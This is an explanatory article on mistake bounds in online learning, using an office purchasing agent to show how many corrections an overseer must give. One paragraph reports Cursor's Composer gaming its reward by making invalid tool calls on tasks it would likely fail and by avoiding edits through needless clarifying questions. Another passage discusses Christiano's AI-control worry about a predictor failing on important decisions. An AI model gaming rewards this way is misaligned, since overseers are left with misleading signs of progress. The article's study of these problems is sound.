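# How many errors an overseer must tolerate before a learner converges on intended behaviour

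## The correction loop and what counts as an error

A mistake bound is an upper limit on the number of errors a learning system can make, however long it runs. The idea comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning theory that studies systems that learn while they work, one case at a time, with no separate training period. People who put an AI system to work often expect to correct it as they go, by objecting when it does something they did not want so that it adjusts. The theory bears on how many such errors they must tolerate before the system does what they intended. In some settings it gives an exact worst-case number, while in others it shows that no finite limit exists.

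The computer scientist Nick Littlestone introduced the standard model in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (1988). It divides learning into a sequence of trials, or rounds. In each round, the learner faces a situation and chooses an action; in the simplest version, there are only two possible actions. The overseer, meaning whoever judges the learner, then gives the right answer, and the learner updates before the next round. Because the learner acts before seeing the answer, it can use only the answers from earlier rounds. The model places no restrictions on which situations appear, so an adversary may choose them and arrange them in the most damaging order. This adversary is a device for proving worst-case guarantees and need not correspond to a real opponent.

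It is easy to confuse what the owner wants, what the overseer says, and what the learner does in this loop. In round t, the learner faces situation x<sub>t</sub> and takes action a<sub>t</sub>, and the overseer gives feedback y<sub>t</sub>. The intended behaviour, h*, is a rule that assigns the right action to every situation. An error is a round in which a<sub>t</sub> differs from h*(x<sub>t</sub>), and a correction is a round in which a<sub>t</sub> differs from y<sub>t</sub>. Littlestone assumed that the feedback always matches the intended behaviour, so in his model errors and corrections are the same rounds. Without that assumption, they can differ, because an overseer can reject a correct action or let an error pass.

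In practice, a learner's errors can go uncorrected. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a correction loop for Composer, Cursor's coding model. The company turns users' responses into rewards, trains on them, and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. At first its engineers discarded every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since the reward function did not penalise code that Composer had not written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. In both cases, a count of corrections would have suggested progress even though Composer was making what its developers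 considered errors.

Most theorems in the field count the learner's disagreements with the feedback, because the feedback is all the learner receives. They bound the number of departures from intended behaviour only to the extent that the feedback is correct.

### Ten errors for 1,024 limits

The answers must be restricted in some way. The survey *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gives a short argument for this, which it attributes to Cover. The adversary can ask the same question in every round, wait for the learner's answer, and declare the opposite answer correct. The learner is then wrong every time, however it chooses its answers.

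We assume that the learner starts with a set of candidate behaviours, the hypothesis class H, and that some member of H agrees with all the feedback the overseer will ever give. The second assumption is called realizability. A mistake bound for a learning method on H is any number that the method's error count cannot exceed, whichever member of H is correct and whatever sequence of situations the adversary sends.

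Suppose an agent buys supplies for an office. Its owner has a spending limit in mind, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023, which the agent does not know. She wants the agent to ask first if a price is above the limit and otherwise to buy without asking. The agent meets prices from $1 to $1,023, one at a time, and after each choice the owner tells it which choice was right. Asking unnecessarily counts as an error, so an agent that asks about a $3 box of pens when the limit is $300 has made one. The hypothesis class has 1,024 members, one for each possible limit.

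An obvious method is to pick any limit that fits everything the owner has said so far and act on it. Shalev-Shwartz calls this method Consistent and shows that it can make as many as |H| − 1 errors, where |H| is the number of candidates. In the example, that is 1,023 errors. This can happen if the true limit is $0 and the agent always picks the highest limit still possible. The first item costs $1,023 and the agent buys it. The owner objects, which removes one candidate. The next item costs $1,022, and so on down to $1. The owner has to make 1,023 corrections even though each one is accurate and the agent heeds them all.

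The halving algorithm makes far fewer errors with the same feedback. It keeps a list of the limits that fit every answer so far. If most of them would permit the purchase, the agent buys. If most would forbid it, the agent asks. A tie can go either way. When the agent errs, every limit on the side it followed was wrong about this price, so at least half the list is removed. The list starts with 1,024 limits, so after M errors at most 1,024/2<sup>M</sup> remain. The true limit fits every answer, so at least one limit always remains. Hence 2<sup>M</sup> ≤ 1,024, and M is at most log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) = 10.

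The proof uses nothing about prices. As Littlestone showed, building on versions of the idea by several earlier writers, the method makes at most log<sub>2</sub>|H| errors on any finite class. The office agent can actually reach its ceiling. Let the true limit be 0 again, let ties go to buying, and let the prices be $512, $256, $128 and so on, halving down to $1. Each price splits the surviving limits evenly, the agent buys each time, and it is wrong all ten times. (For some other classes the worst case lies well below the logarithm; a quantity called the Littlestone dimension gives the exact figure.)

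The ceiling on errors grows logarithmically with the number of candidates. If the owner's limit could be any number of cents up to $1,023.99, there would be 102,400 candidates instead of 1,024, and the ceiling would rise only from 10 to 16. To guarantee this ceiling, the agent has to keep track of every candidate, which is easy with a thousand limits but infeasible for most classes of interest.

Littlestone noted that the bound still holds if the learner changes its list only after errors and ignores the rounds it got right. For the guarantee to hold, the overseer must correct every error but does not have to approve correct answers, though approvals can speed up learning.

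### When the answers fit no candidate

Suppose the owner approves a $60 purchase on Monday and rejects a $50 one on Tuesday. No spending limit fits both answers, so no candidates survive and the halving algorithm has no majority to follow. The owner may have answered wrongly on one of the two days, or her rule may depend on what the item is as well as what it costs. Either way, the setting is no longer realizable, so the bound of ten no longer holds.

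For such cases the theory replaces the absolute count with a relative one. The learner's regret after T rounds is its number of disagreements with the feedback, minus the number that the best single member of H would have had on the same rounds:

Regret<sub>T</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> 1[a<sub>t</sub> ≠ y<sub>t</sub>] − min<sub>h∈H</sub> Σ<sub>t</sub> 1[h(x<sub>t</sub>) ≠ y<sub>t</sub>]

where 1[·] is 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise, and both sums run over the T rounds. Cover's adversary defeats a predictable learner by this standard too. Take a class with only two members, "always buy" and "always ask". The adversary contradicts the learner in all T rounds, while the better of the two fixed rules is wrong in at most half of them, so the regret is at least T/2. The way out is for the learner to randomise, provided that the adversary has to settle each answer before the learner's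 coin lands. Under that condition, as Shalev-Shwartz shows, some method keeps the expected regret below √(0.5 ln|H| · T). For the 1,024 limits and 10,000 purchases this comes to about 186. The figure grows with T, unlike the ten errors of the realizable case, but it shrinks as a share of all purchases, and here it is already under 2 per cent.

A learner with low regret can still make many errors, or make them where they matter most. If the owner's real rule depends on the item, even the best spending limit may often conflict with her decisions, and a learner that matches that limit will do no better. Regret is also a total, so good performance on trivial predictions can offset failures on important ones. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives an extreme example in *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on the site Arbital. A predictor is guaranteed only to do as well overall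 as any human could, but it happens to be far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. It could then make a completely wrong prediction whenever someone relies on it for an important decision, and its successes on the trivial detail would keep its total at human level. The ordinary guarantee permits this, though Christiano thinks it would be very unnatural behaviour for a predictor and suggests a stricter standard of comparison to rule it out.

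### A count without dates

Suppose that in the realizable case, where the bound is strongest, the office agent buys only $5 items in its first year and the owner approves every purchase. The agent has made no errors, but it has learned almost nothing about the owner's limit, because the approvals rule out only $0 to $4 and leave 1,019 other possibilities. The maximum number of future errors has fallen from ten to nine. When the agent first considers a $600 item, 595 of the remaining limits would forbid the purchase and 424 would permit it, so the agent asks. If the owner's limit is $700, asking is an error. If the item had cost $500, most of the remaining limits would have permitted it, and the agent would have bought it. With a limit of $50, that purchase would have been ten times what the owner allowed.

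This does not contradict the theorem. Littlestone wrote that because the adversary chooses the situations, "we cannot say how early the learner will make the mistakes." In his own, similar example, one situation repeats any number of times before unfamiliar ones appear. The bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur, so a long run without errors may only mean that the situations were easy.

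One could instead measure a learner by when it makes its last error, and research on learning without a deadline has often preferred this measure. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) object that guarantees of eventual success don't account for the errors made along the way, so they count those errors. An overseer would like both measures, but only the count is available for the office agent, because the time of its last error depends entirely on when the expensive items arrive.

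Christiano notes in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016) that a learner may stay ignorant of part of its domain for a long time because that part never comes up, but in that case the ignorance does no harm. He worries that errors may happen at inopportune moments, which limiting the total number of errors doesn't prevent. How much this matters depends on whether any single error could be catastrophic.

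### Why the feedback cannot stop

Christiano's essay argues largely against relying on the usual division of machine learning into a training period and a period of use. However thorough the training, the data will miss some features of the world, so developers can't realistically declare the learning finished at any point. He writes that if they train a system for a month and then release a static version of it, nobody can guarantee anything about its behaviour without strong assumptions about the training data. If the world differs from that data, the system may make the same error over and over. A rigorous bound on the number of errors requires that someone keeps telling the learner when it has erred and that the learner keeps learning from it.

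If the office agent stops updating after its year of $5 purchases, with 1,019 limits still on the list, its vote will favour buying at every price up to $514. If the owner's limit is $50, the agent will wrongly buy every item priced from $51 to $514 for as long as it runs. An identical agent that keeps updating can make at most nine more errors.

Most large language models have been closer to the frozen agent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, and the model learns nothing from its users until the developers train a successor. A coding assistant can therefore repeat a mistake on someone's project after a hundred corrections. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from the same period,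 likewise reports that praise and criticism in a chat do not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

A model with fixed weights can still act differently after a correction if the correction stays in the text it is reading or in a stored note that it consults later. Such a model still counts as a learner under the theory, which defines a learner as any function from past rounds to the next action. But the bound of ten was proved for an agent that rules out every refuted limit and never restores one. Whether a language model uses its notes that consistently has to be tested empirically.

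Cursor's Composer learns from its users in batches, so the same model serves everyone for the hours between versions. An error that would count once in Littlestone's protocol can recur many times before the next update. Errors can also recur uncorrected when the overseer reviews only a fraction of the decisions.

### What "converges" means

In this theory, a learner converges on the intended behaviour if it makes only finitely many errors in an endless sequence of rounds. The definition does not limit when the last error can occur, or specify whether the same maximum number of errors must apply to every candidate behaviour.

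Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, distinguishes two versions of the requirement. The stricter version requires a single number to bound the errors whichever member of H is correct, as ten does for the office agent. The looser version lets the bound depend on which member is correct. If the $1,023 cap is removed, so that the owner's limit could be any whole number of dollars and prices have no maximum, no single number is enough, because each doubling of the range allows the adversary one more error. The agent can still converge, however. Lu's method divides the class into a sequence of smaller ones (limits below $2, below $4, below $8 and so on), runs a separate learner for each, and follows whichever has the best record after a penalty for coming late in the sequence. The proof gives a ceiling of 36 errors if the true limit is $5 and 400 if it is $600. These ceilings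 are loose, but they hold for every possible sequence of prices. The owner would know that the errors must end but could not state in advance how many to expect.

Lu also points out that his looser version requires the overseer to fix a rule before the first round, while the classic model requires only that the answers so far always fit some member of the class. So the bound of ten covers an owner who starts without a definite limit and makes one up as the prices come in, as long as she never contradicts herself.

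Often no one can tell when the last error has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (first published in 2002, revised in 2026) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when inquiry has reached the truth, and gives the example of an ornithologist who looks at one raven after another. When she sees the first black raven, she concludes that all ravens are black, and she gives up that conclusion if she ever sees one of another colour. Whatever the ravens are like, she eventually settles on an answer that fits every raven she will ever see. But if all of them are black, she can never be sure that they are.

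In the office agent's case, it is at least possible to know when the errors are over. If the owner approves a purchase at $300 and rejects one at $301, only one limit remains possible and the agent will make no more errors, assuming the owner's rule was a spending limit to begin with. An office that buys only $5 items will never get this evidence.

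## The exact number of errors in the worst case

The halving algorithm guarantees that the office agent makes at most ten errors, because there are 1,024 possible limits. In a 1988 paper, Littlestone defined a quantity, now called the Littlestone dimension and written d here, that equals the smallest number of errors any deterministic learner can guarantee in the realizable setting. (A deterministic learner always acts the same way after the same history.) For the office agent, d is exactly ten, so no deterministic agent can guarantee fewer errors. For another class with 1,024 members, d can be as low as one, so the number of candidates is not always a good guide to the number of errors.

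### Mistake trees

If an owner's limit is $0, $1, $2 or $3, an adversary planning which prices to show can start with a $2 item. If the right answer is to buy, the limit is $2 or $3, and the adversary shows a $3 item next. If the right answer is to ask, the limit is $0 or $1, and the adversary shows a $1 item next. After two items, every combination of answers leaves exactly one possible limit.

This plan is a mistake tree, in which each branching point is a situation and its two branches are the two possible right answers. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, at least one member of the class gives all the answers along that path. A tree is complete if all these paths have the same length, which is the tree's depth. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree it shatters. A class with one member has dimension 0, an empty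 class has dimension −1 by convention, and a class that shatters complete trees of every depth has infinite dimension.

The four limits have dimension 2. They are too few to fill a complete tree of depth 3, which has eight leaves. Each leaf needs a different candidate, because any two paths split at a situation where they require different answers. In general, a class of dimension d has at least 2<sup>d</sup> members, so d is at most log<sub>2</sub>|H|.

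*Verify to Amplify* (2026), which applies this theory to programs that check a language model's reasoning, describes a mistake tree as an adversary's strategy against a deterministic learner. Each branching point has two branches so that the adversary can make the learner wrong whichever way it acts.

### Why no learner can guarantee fewer than d errors

Suppose the class shatters a complete tree of depth d. The adversary presents the situation at the root, waits for the learner's action and declares the opposite action correct. It then follows the branch for that answer and does the same at the next situation. After j errors, a complete tree of depth d − j remains, so the adversary can continue until the learner has made d errors. At least one candidate in the class fits all d answers, so the adversary can name it as the intended behaviour without having given any false feedback.

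If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can fix the rule in advance. Anyone who knows the learner's method can play out the whole game beforehand and write down the sequence of situations and the candidate rule left at the end. An honest owner who had that rule in mind from the start, and happened to meet those situations in that order, would see the same d errors.

### A learner that never exceeds d

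Littlestone also described a learner, the Standard Optimal Algorithm, that makes at most d errors on any sequence of situations. Like the halving algorithm, it keeps a list V of the candidates that fit every answer so far, and each new situation splits V into the candidates that would buy and those that would ask. It follows the group with the larger Littlestone dimension, whereas the halving algorithm follows the group with more candidates.

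Suppose V has dimension m. At least one of the two lists must have a dimension below m. If both had dimension m, each would shatter a complete tree of depth m, and joining the two trees under the current situation would give a complete tree of depth m + 1 that V shatters. When the learner errs, it is left with the list it did not follow, whose dimension is at most m − 1, so each error lowers the dimension by at least one. A correct action cannot raise the dimension, because it only removes candidates. The dimension starts at d. Once it reaches 0, a single candidate remains, since two candidates would differ in some situation and that situation would give a tree of depth 1. The learner then makes no more errors.

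Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) remark in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that shattered trees are an obvious obstacle to learning, and that Littlestone's theorem shows they are the only one. They add that comparable quantities in learning theory usually give only the order of magnitude of the answer, whereas the Littlestone dimension gives the exact number.

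The halving algorithm can do worse than d, as Littlestone showed with a class of nine candidates. In an office version of his example, the agent orders from eight suppliers. The owner either distrusts exactly one of the first five, or she distrusts the sixth and perhaps also the seventh, the eighth or both. The first order would go to the sixth supplier. Five of the nine candidates permit it, so the halving algorithm buys. If that is wrong, the four remaining candidates cover every combination of trust and distrust for the seventh and eighth suppliers, so the adversary can force two more errors, for a total of three. The Standard Optimal Algorithm asks about the sixth supplier, because the four candidates that forbid the order have dimension 2 and the five that permit it have dimension 1. If asking was unnecessary, the owner distrusts just one of the first five suppliers, and the agent can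 make only one more error, for a worst-case total of two.

Following the majority works poorly in this example because it doesn't account for how hard the remaining candidates are to tell apart. The better rule, however, requires the learner to compute the dimension of two lists in every round, which is hard for most classes.

### One spending limit, in dollars and in real numbers

With 1,024 possible limits, the adversary opens with a $512 item. Half the limits permit the purchase and half forbid it, so 512 remain possible whatever the agent does. Suppose the agent buys and the owner objects. Her limit is then at most $511, and the next item costs $256. The agent asks, and she tells it that it should have bought. Now the limit is between $256 and $511, so the next item costs $384. Each error halves the number of possible limits, from 1,024 to 512, then 256, until the tenth error leaves only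 one. Hence d is at least ten. The halving algorithm shows that d is at most ten, so for spending limits no method can guarantee fewer errors than halving.

For c consecutive possible limits, the worst-case number of errors is exactly log<sub>2</sub>(c), rounded down. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, credit this result to Maass and Turán and give a short proof. Any price splits the limits still possible into a lower and an upper group, and the adversary is guaranteed to keep only the smaller group, so it does best with the most even split. The ceiling of 16 errors for a limit set in cents is therefore exact.

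If prices and limits can instead be any real numbers from 0 to 1,023, the adversary can keep halving the range forever. After n errors, the remaining range is 1,023/2<sup>n</sup> dollars wide and still contains infinitely many possible limits. The class shatters complete trees of every depth, so d is infinite and no mistake bound exists, even though the owner's rule is still a single number.

With real-valued limits, the adversary can keep a predictable agent wrong in every round forever. This is worse than the earlier case of whole-dollar limits without a cap, where each limit had its own finite bound. The adversary narrows the range of possible limits slightly more than each answer requires, so that the range stays clear of the prices already shown. The shrinking ranges then close in on at least one limit that fits every answer. Settling for low regret does not help either. Bun, Livni and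 Moran (2021) note in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that a learner can make its regret a vanishing share of the rounds only if d is finite.

The owner may not care that d is infinite. If the agent always acts on the wider part of the live range, each error at least halves that range, and 17 errors make it narrower than a cent. Every later error is about a price within a cent of her limit. A mistake bound counts such an error the same as a $500 overspend, so an infinite d can come entirely from distinctions that nobody needs the agent to make. Rounding to whole cents brings d back to 16.

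### Size and structure

Suppose instead that the owner forbids exactly one item in a catalogue of a million. The base-2 logarithm of a million is just under 20, so counting candidates allows for as many as 19 errors. But d is 1, because the agent can buy everything until the owner objects, and her first objection identifies the forbidden item. Littlestone gave an example of this kind and noted that even the halving algorithm errs at most once on it, so the counting estimate is poor even though the algorithm does well.

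A spending limit takes more errors to learn than a single forbidden item because, at each step, either answer can leave half of the remaining candidates. With one forbidden item, an objection always leaves only one candidate, so a complete tree can have at most one level.

The same contrast appears in infinite classes. Bun, Livni and Moran point out that rules described by polynomial equations of a fixed degree have a finite d, but that d may become infinite if inequalities replace the equations. Suppose each item is a point on a plane, given by its price and weight, and the owner objects to exactly the items on some straight line. An agent that assumes every new item lies off the line until it knows the line makes at most two errors, because two objections fix the line. If she instead objects to everything on one side of the line, d is infinite, because such rules include price limits that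 can be any real number.

Daga and Ramu found the exact values for rules between these extremes. Suppose the owner wants the agent to buy without asking only inside a certain price band, because she distrusts very cheap goods as well as expensive ones. Prices from $1 to $1,023 allow 523,777 bands, including an empty one that permits nothing, and d is 18. There are almost twice as many one-item rules, a million, but the learner makes only one error on them in the worst case.

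An obvious method for bands is to ask about everything until a price turns out to lie inside the band, then search for the two ends separately. The adversary starts with a $512 item, and the agent asks unnecessarily. The lower end can now be any of 512 prices, and so can the upper end. The agent can make nine errors in each search, for a total of 19 including the first. The Standard Optimal Algorithm avoids the extra error by buying the $512 item, even though the owner has not yet approved anything, because the set of bands that contain $512 has dimension 18, the same as the whole class.

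This boldness helps the agent only in the worst case. Daga and Ramu built an efficient optimal learner and tested it on 1,000 randomly drawn bands, with the 1,023 prices in random order. It made 9.0 errors on average, compared with 6.8 for the obvious method.

If the owner may have several separate bands, the learner must find two ends for each. Once there are enough prices, doubling their range adds exactly two errors per band. The values for two and three bands in the following table come from Daga and Ramu's formulas, which they verified in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

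| The owner's rule | Candidates | Ceiling from counting | Exact worst case (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forbidden item in a million | 1,000,000 | 19 | 1 |
| One spending limit, whole dollars | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| One price band | 523,777 | 18 | 18 |
| Up to two price bands | about 45.5 billion | 35 | 33 |
| Up to three price bands | about 1.6 quadrillion | 50 | 46 |
| Objects to items on one straight line | infinite | none | 2 |
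| One spending limit, real numbers | infinite | none | infinite |

The number of candidates only sets an upper limit on d. To know how many corrections to expect, an owner has to consider what kind of distinctions her rule might draw and what the agent may assume about how different cases relate. Daga and Ramu prove that when a rule consists of independent parts for separate groups of situations, the dimensions of the parts add up. So d is 500 if the owner may have a different limit for each of 50 categories of supplies, but still ten if the agent can assume that one limit covers all of them.

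### Rules that depend on a few features

A rule often depends on only a few of a situation's many features. Suppose each order has n yes-or-no features, such as a new supplier or a delivery from abroad, and the owner wants the agent to ask whenever any of r particular features is present. The agent does not know which r they are. With 1,000 features and r = 5, there are about eight trillion possible rules. The halving algorithm would make at most 42 errors, but it would have to keep track of all eight trillion rules.

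Littlestone's Winnow algorithm stores only one number per feature, its weight. Every weight starts at 1. The agent adds up the weights of the features that are present, asks if the total exceeds n/2, and otherwise buys. It changes the weights only after an error:

- If it asked unnecessarily, none of the features present can be among the r that matter, so it sets their weights to zero.
- If it bought when it should have asked, at least one of the features present matters, so it doubles the weights of all of them.

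The bound follows from two observations about the weights. Doubling happens only when the weights of the features present add up to n/2 or less, so no weight ever exceeds n. Every wrong purchase doubles the weight of at least one feature that matters, and those weights never drop to zero. Each can double at most log<sub>2</sub>(n) times on its way from 1 to n, so the agent makes at most r log<sub>2</sub>(n) wrong purchases. The second observation concerns the sum of all the weights, which starts at n and cannot become negative. A wrong purchase adds at most n/2 to it, and an unnecessary question removes at least n/2. There can therefore be at most two more unnecessary questions than wrong purchases, and the total number of errors is at most

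2r log<sub>2</sub>(n) + 2.

For r = 5, this comes to 101 errors with 1,000 features and 201 with a million. Littlestone also proved that no learner can guarantee fewer than r⌊log<sub>2</sub>(n/r)⌋ errors (the brackets mean rounding down), which is 35 with 1,000 features. Winnow's guarantee in that case is therefore within a factor of three of the best possible, and the computation it needs in each round grows only in proportion to n.

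A learner can also make far more errors than its class of rules requires. The Perceptron, an older algorithm, also keeps one weight per feature but adjusts the weights by adding and subtracting. Kivinen and Warmuth (1995), in *The Perceptron algorithm vs. Winnow*, describe an adversary that forces it to make (n − r + 1)/2 errors on the same rules. That is 498 errors with 1,000 features and almost half a million with a million features. The overseer, the feedback and the set of possible rules are the same for both algorithms, so knowing d is not enough to predict how many corrections a particular learner will need.

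Winnow's figure of about r log n applies if the owner wants to be asked when any of the r features is present, or only when all of them are. If she instead wants to be asked when at least two of five warning signs appear, there are still about eight trillion possible rules, so halving still makes at most 42 errors, but Littlestone's upper bound for a second version of Winnow rises to just over 1,000. He had no lower bound to show how much of that increase was unavoidable. He also warned that the first version cannot cope with errors in the feedback, because if a false correction sets the weight of an important feature to zero, doubling cannot restore it.

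### What randomising saves

The adversary in Littlestone's proof knows what the learner will do next. A learner can prevent this by choosing its actions at random. Filmus and colleagues worked out how much this helps when the adversary knows the probability of each action but not which one the learner will choose.

The lowest expected number of errors a learner can guarantee equals the randomised Littlestone dimension of the class. This dimension is defined using the trees that the class shatters, including those whose paths differ in length. Each tree has an expected path length, which is the average number of steps from the root to a leaf when a fair coin toss decides which way to go at each branching point. The randomised dimension is half the largest expected path length among these trees.

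The half comes from an adversary who takes this random walk and uses the coin tosses as the right answers. Whatever probability the learner has chosen, it is then wrong with probability 1/2 in each round. In the other direction, a randomised version of the Standard Optimal Algorithm matches this number. Let R<sub>buy</sub> and R<sub>ask</sub> be the randomised dimensions of the candidates that would buy and those that would ask. The learner buys with probability

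p = (1 + R<sub>buy</sub> − R<sub>ask</sub>)/2,

or with certainty one way or the other if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. The formula balances the two possible answers, so that the chance of an error now plus the expected errors still to come is the same for both.

By Daga and Ramu's formula for thresholds, the randomised dimension for 1,024 spending limits is 5. If the first item costs $512, the agent buys it with probability 1/2. If it costs $256, then 768 limits permit the purchase and 256 forbid it. These two sets of limits have randomised dimensions of 4.75 and 4, so the agent buys with probability 7/8.

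Randomising saves at most half the errors. A complete tree of depth d has an expected path length of d, so the randomised dimension is at least d/2. Randomising halves the errors for spending limits and nearly halves them for price bands. With 1,023 prices, the expected number for price bands is between about 9.4 and 10, compared with 18 for a deterministic learner. With one forbidden item in a million, randomising saves almost nothing. The adversary can go through the catalogue and toss a coin at each item to decide whether it is the forbidden one. The expected path length is just under 2, so the agent must still expect almost one error.

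The five expected errors are an average over the agent's coin tosses. If the prices split the live limits evenly every time, the agent still has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong on all ten. As with regret, the average also holds only if the owner settles her answer before the coin lands. If she instead always rejects what the agent has just done, she can still cause ten errors.

Coin tosses help far more when the learner may follow only rules that belong to the class. The agent that buys everything until the first objection breaks this restriction, because it acts as if nothing were forbidden, and that rule is not one of the million candidates. In *Optimal Randomized Proper Online Learning*, Chase and Mehalel (2026) study learners that must commit to a member of the class before each situation arrives. This restriction makes sense if only the decisions in the class are feasible, or if people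 need to be able to interpret the rule in force.

In every round of the catalogue example, a restricted agent must treat some item as forbidden. If the agent is deterministic, the adversary can present that item and call it permitted, causing 999,999 errors even though d is 1. If the agent instead chooses at random among the items not yet cleared, and the adversary works through the catalogue, the expected number of errors is 1/1,000,000 + 1/999,999 + … + 1/2, or about 13. Chase and Mehalel prove that for every class with a finite d, a randomised restricted learner can keep its expected errors over T rounds to a constant times d log T. For some classes no restricted learner can do better, so the guaranteed limit rises slowly with the number of rounds, whereas an unrestricted learner never makes more than d errors.

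## How the number changes with who chooses the situations

An agent that always assumed the highest limit still possible made 1,023 errors when prices fell a dollar at a time. Suppose instead that each price is drawn at random, with every whole-dollar price from $1 to $1,023 equally likely. If the owner's limit is still $0, the same agent makes only about 7.5 errors on average, however long it runs. It errs at a given price only if that price turns up before every lower one, because an objection to a lower price would already have ruled out the higher one. Among the prices from $1 to $k, the $k item turns up first with probability 1/k, so the expected number of errors is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,023, or about 7.5.

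The owner's feedback is accurate in both cases, and the set of possible limits is the same. The Littlestone dimension d bounds the number of errors for the worst possible source of situations, so an owner who knows something about the real source can often expect fewer.

### Independent draws and the VC dimension

If the situations come independently from one fixed probability distribution, the number of errors depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, v, which is the size of the largest set of situations that the class can label in every possible way. A spending limit can permit or forbid any single price, but no limit permits a $300 item and forbids a $200 one, so v is 1. For price bands, v is 2, because no band permits $100 and $300 but forbids $200. If the owner objects to everything on one side of a straight line in price and weight, v is 3.

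The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, because the adversary in a mistake tree can choose the next situation based on the last answer, whereas the VC dimension requires one set of situations that is fixed whatever the answers are. The gap can be very large, as with limits that can be any real number, where the Littlestone dimension is infinite but the VC dimension is still 1.

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1988), in *Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, introduced a learner for this setting, now called the one-inclusion graph algorithm. After n labelled examples, its probability of error on the next one is at most v/(n + 1), so in round t it is at most v/t. The algorithm works as follows:

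1. The learner takes the t situations it has met, including the new one, and lists every pattern of answers that the class allows on them.
2. It draws an arrow between any two patterns that differ in exactly one situation. The directions of the arrows must not depend on the order in which the situations arrived.
3. The earlier answers leave at most two patterns possible. If two remain, they differ only in the new situation, so an arrow joins them, and the learner acts according to the pattern the arrow points to.

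The learner errs only if that arrow points away from the correct pattern. For any class, the learner can choose the directions so that at most v arrows leave each pattern. Each arrow leaving the correct pattern corresponds to one of the t situations, and because the draws are independent, each situation is equally likely to be the newest. The probability of an error is therefore at most v/t.

For spending limits, the patterns form a single chain, from "forbid all t prices" to "permit all t prices". Pointing every arrow towards fewer permissions gives a cautious agent, which buys without asking only if the owner has already approved a price at least as high. Pointing every arrow the other way gives the bold agent from the start of this section, which buys unless the owner has already rejected a price at least as low. The cautious agent errs only when a permitted price is higher than every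 earlier permitted price, and the bold agent errs only when a forbidden price is lower than every earlier forbidden price. Each of these events has probability at most 1/t in round t.

The expected number of errors over T rounds is then at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, which is close to ln T + 0.58. With real-valued limits and prices, the bound is about 7.5 errors in 1,000 rounds and 14.4 in a million, whereas an adversary could make a predictable agent err in every round. The price distribution doesn't have to be uniform, and the agent doesn't need to know it. The expected total can still grow without limit, but slowly. Over the last 999,000 of the million rounds, the bound rises by only about seven errors.

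For a general class, the corresponding total is about v ln T. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* (2001) proves that the bound on each round is optimal to within a factor that approaches 1. Particular cases can still be easier. For price bands and 1,023 prices in random order, the bound allows about 14 errors, but the obvious method averaged roughly half that in tests by Daga and Ramu.

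These totals are averages, and some runs can be very bad. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) studies rules that forbid at most one item. Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 items, the owner forbids none of them, and the agent has already seen 500. On average, the chance of an error on the next order is at most 1 in 501. But one way of directing the arrows satisfies the algorithm's requirements and still, for at least one in 1,001 possible histories, makes the agent ask needlessly about every item it has not seen. Other learning methods avoid this because, with probability 1 − δ, their error rate after n examples is at most about v/n plus ln(1/δ)/n, so requiring near-certainty adds little to the bound.

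The bold agent's total number of errors for a spending limit is also fairly predictable. If the limit is $0 and prices are real-valued, its errors in different rounds are independent, and the standard deviation of the total over 1,000 rounds is about 2.4.

### An adversary with limited precision

To keep a predictable agent wrong forever, the adversary has to place each price inside an ever narrower range. Smoothed analysis limits this precision. In each round the adversary chooses a probability distribution, and the situation is drawn at random from it. No set of situations may have more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform draw, where σ, the smoothness parameter, is between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 every draw is uniform, and as σ approaches 0 the adversary regains full control.

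With prices from $0 to $1,023 and σ = 0.01, the adversary must spread each price over at least a hundredth of the range, or about $10. Suppose the agent acts as if the limit lies on the side of the price with the wider range of possible limits. After 17 errors, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original range remains possible. The chance that a price falls inside it is then at most 0.0008 per round, which adds less than one expected error over 1,000 rounds. The expected total is therefore below 18 errors, even if the adversary watches everything the agent does.

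Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved a general bound for classes with two possible answers. It also covers feedback that fits no candidate, so it limits regret and not the absolute number of errors. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the expected regret is at most

√(T v ln(1/σ)) + v ln(T/σ).

They also proved a nearly matching lower bound. Without smoothing, the best possible regret is of order √(T d), which gives no useful guarantee when d is infinite. With smoothing, v replaces d, and the bound depends on the adversary's precision only through a logarithm. If σ falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the adversary can aim a hundred times more precisely, but the first term grows only by a factor of about 1.4.

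The proof is difficult because an adversary who reacts to the learner can make each situation depend on all the earlier ones. Haghtalab and colleagues show how to generate the T situations together with a larger pool of independent uniform draws, about 1/σ per round up to logarithmic factors, so that with high probability the pool contains every situation the adversary produces. If very few draws in the pool fall into a small region, then few of the adversary's situations can fall there either. The learner can therefore work with a finite set of rules, chosen so that every rule in the class differs from one of them only in a small region.

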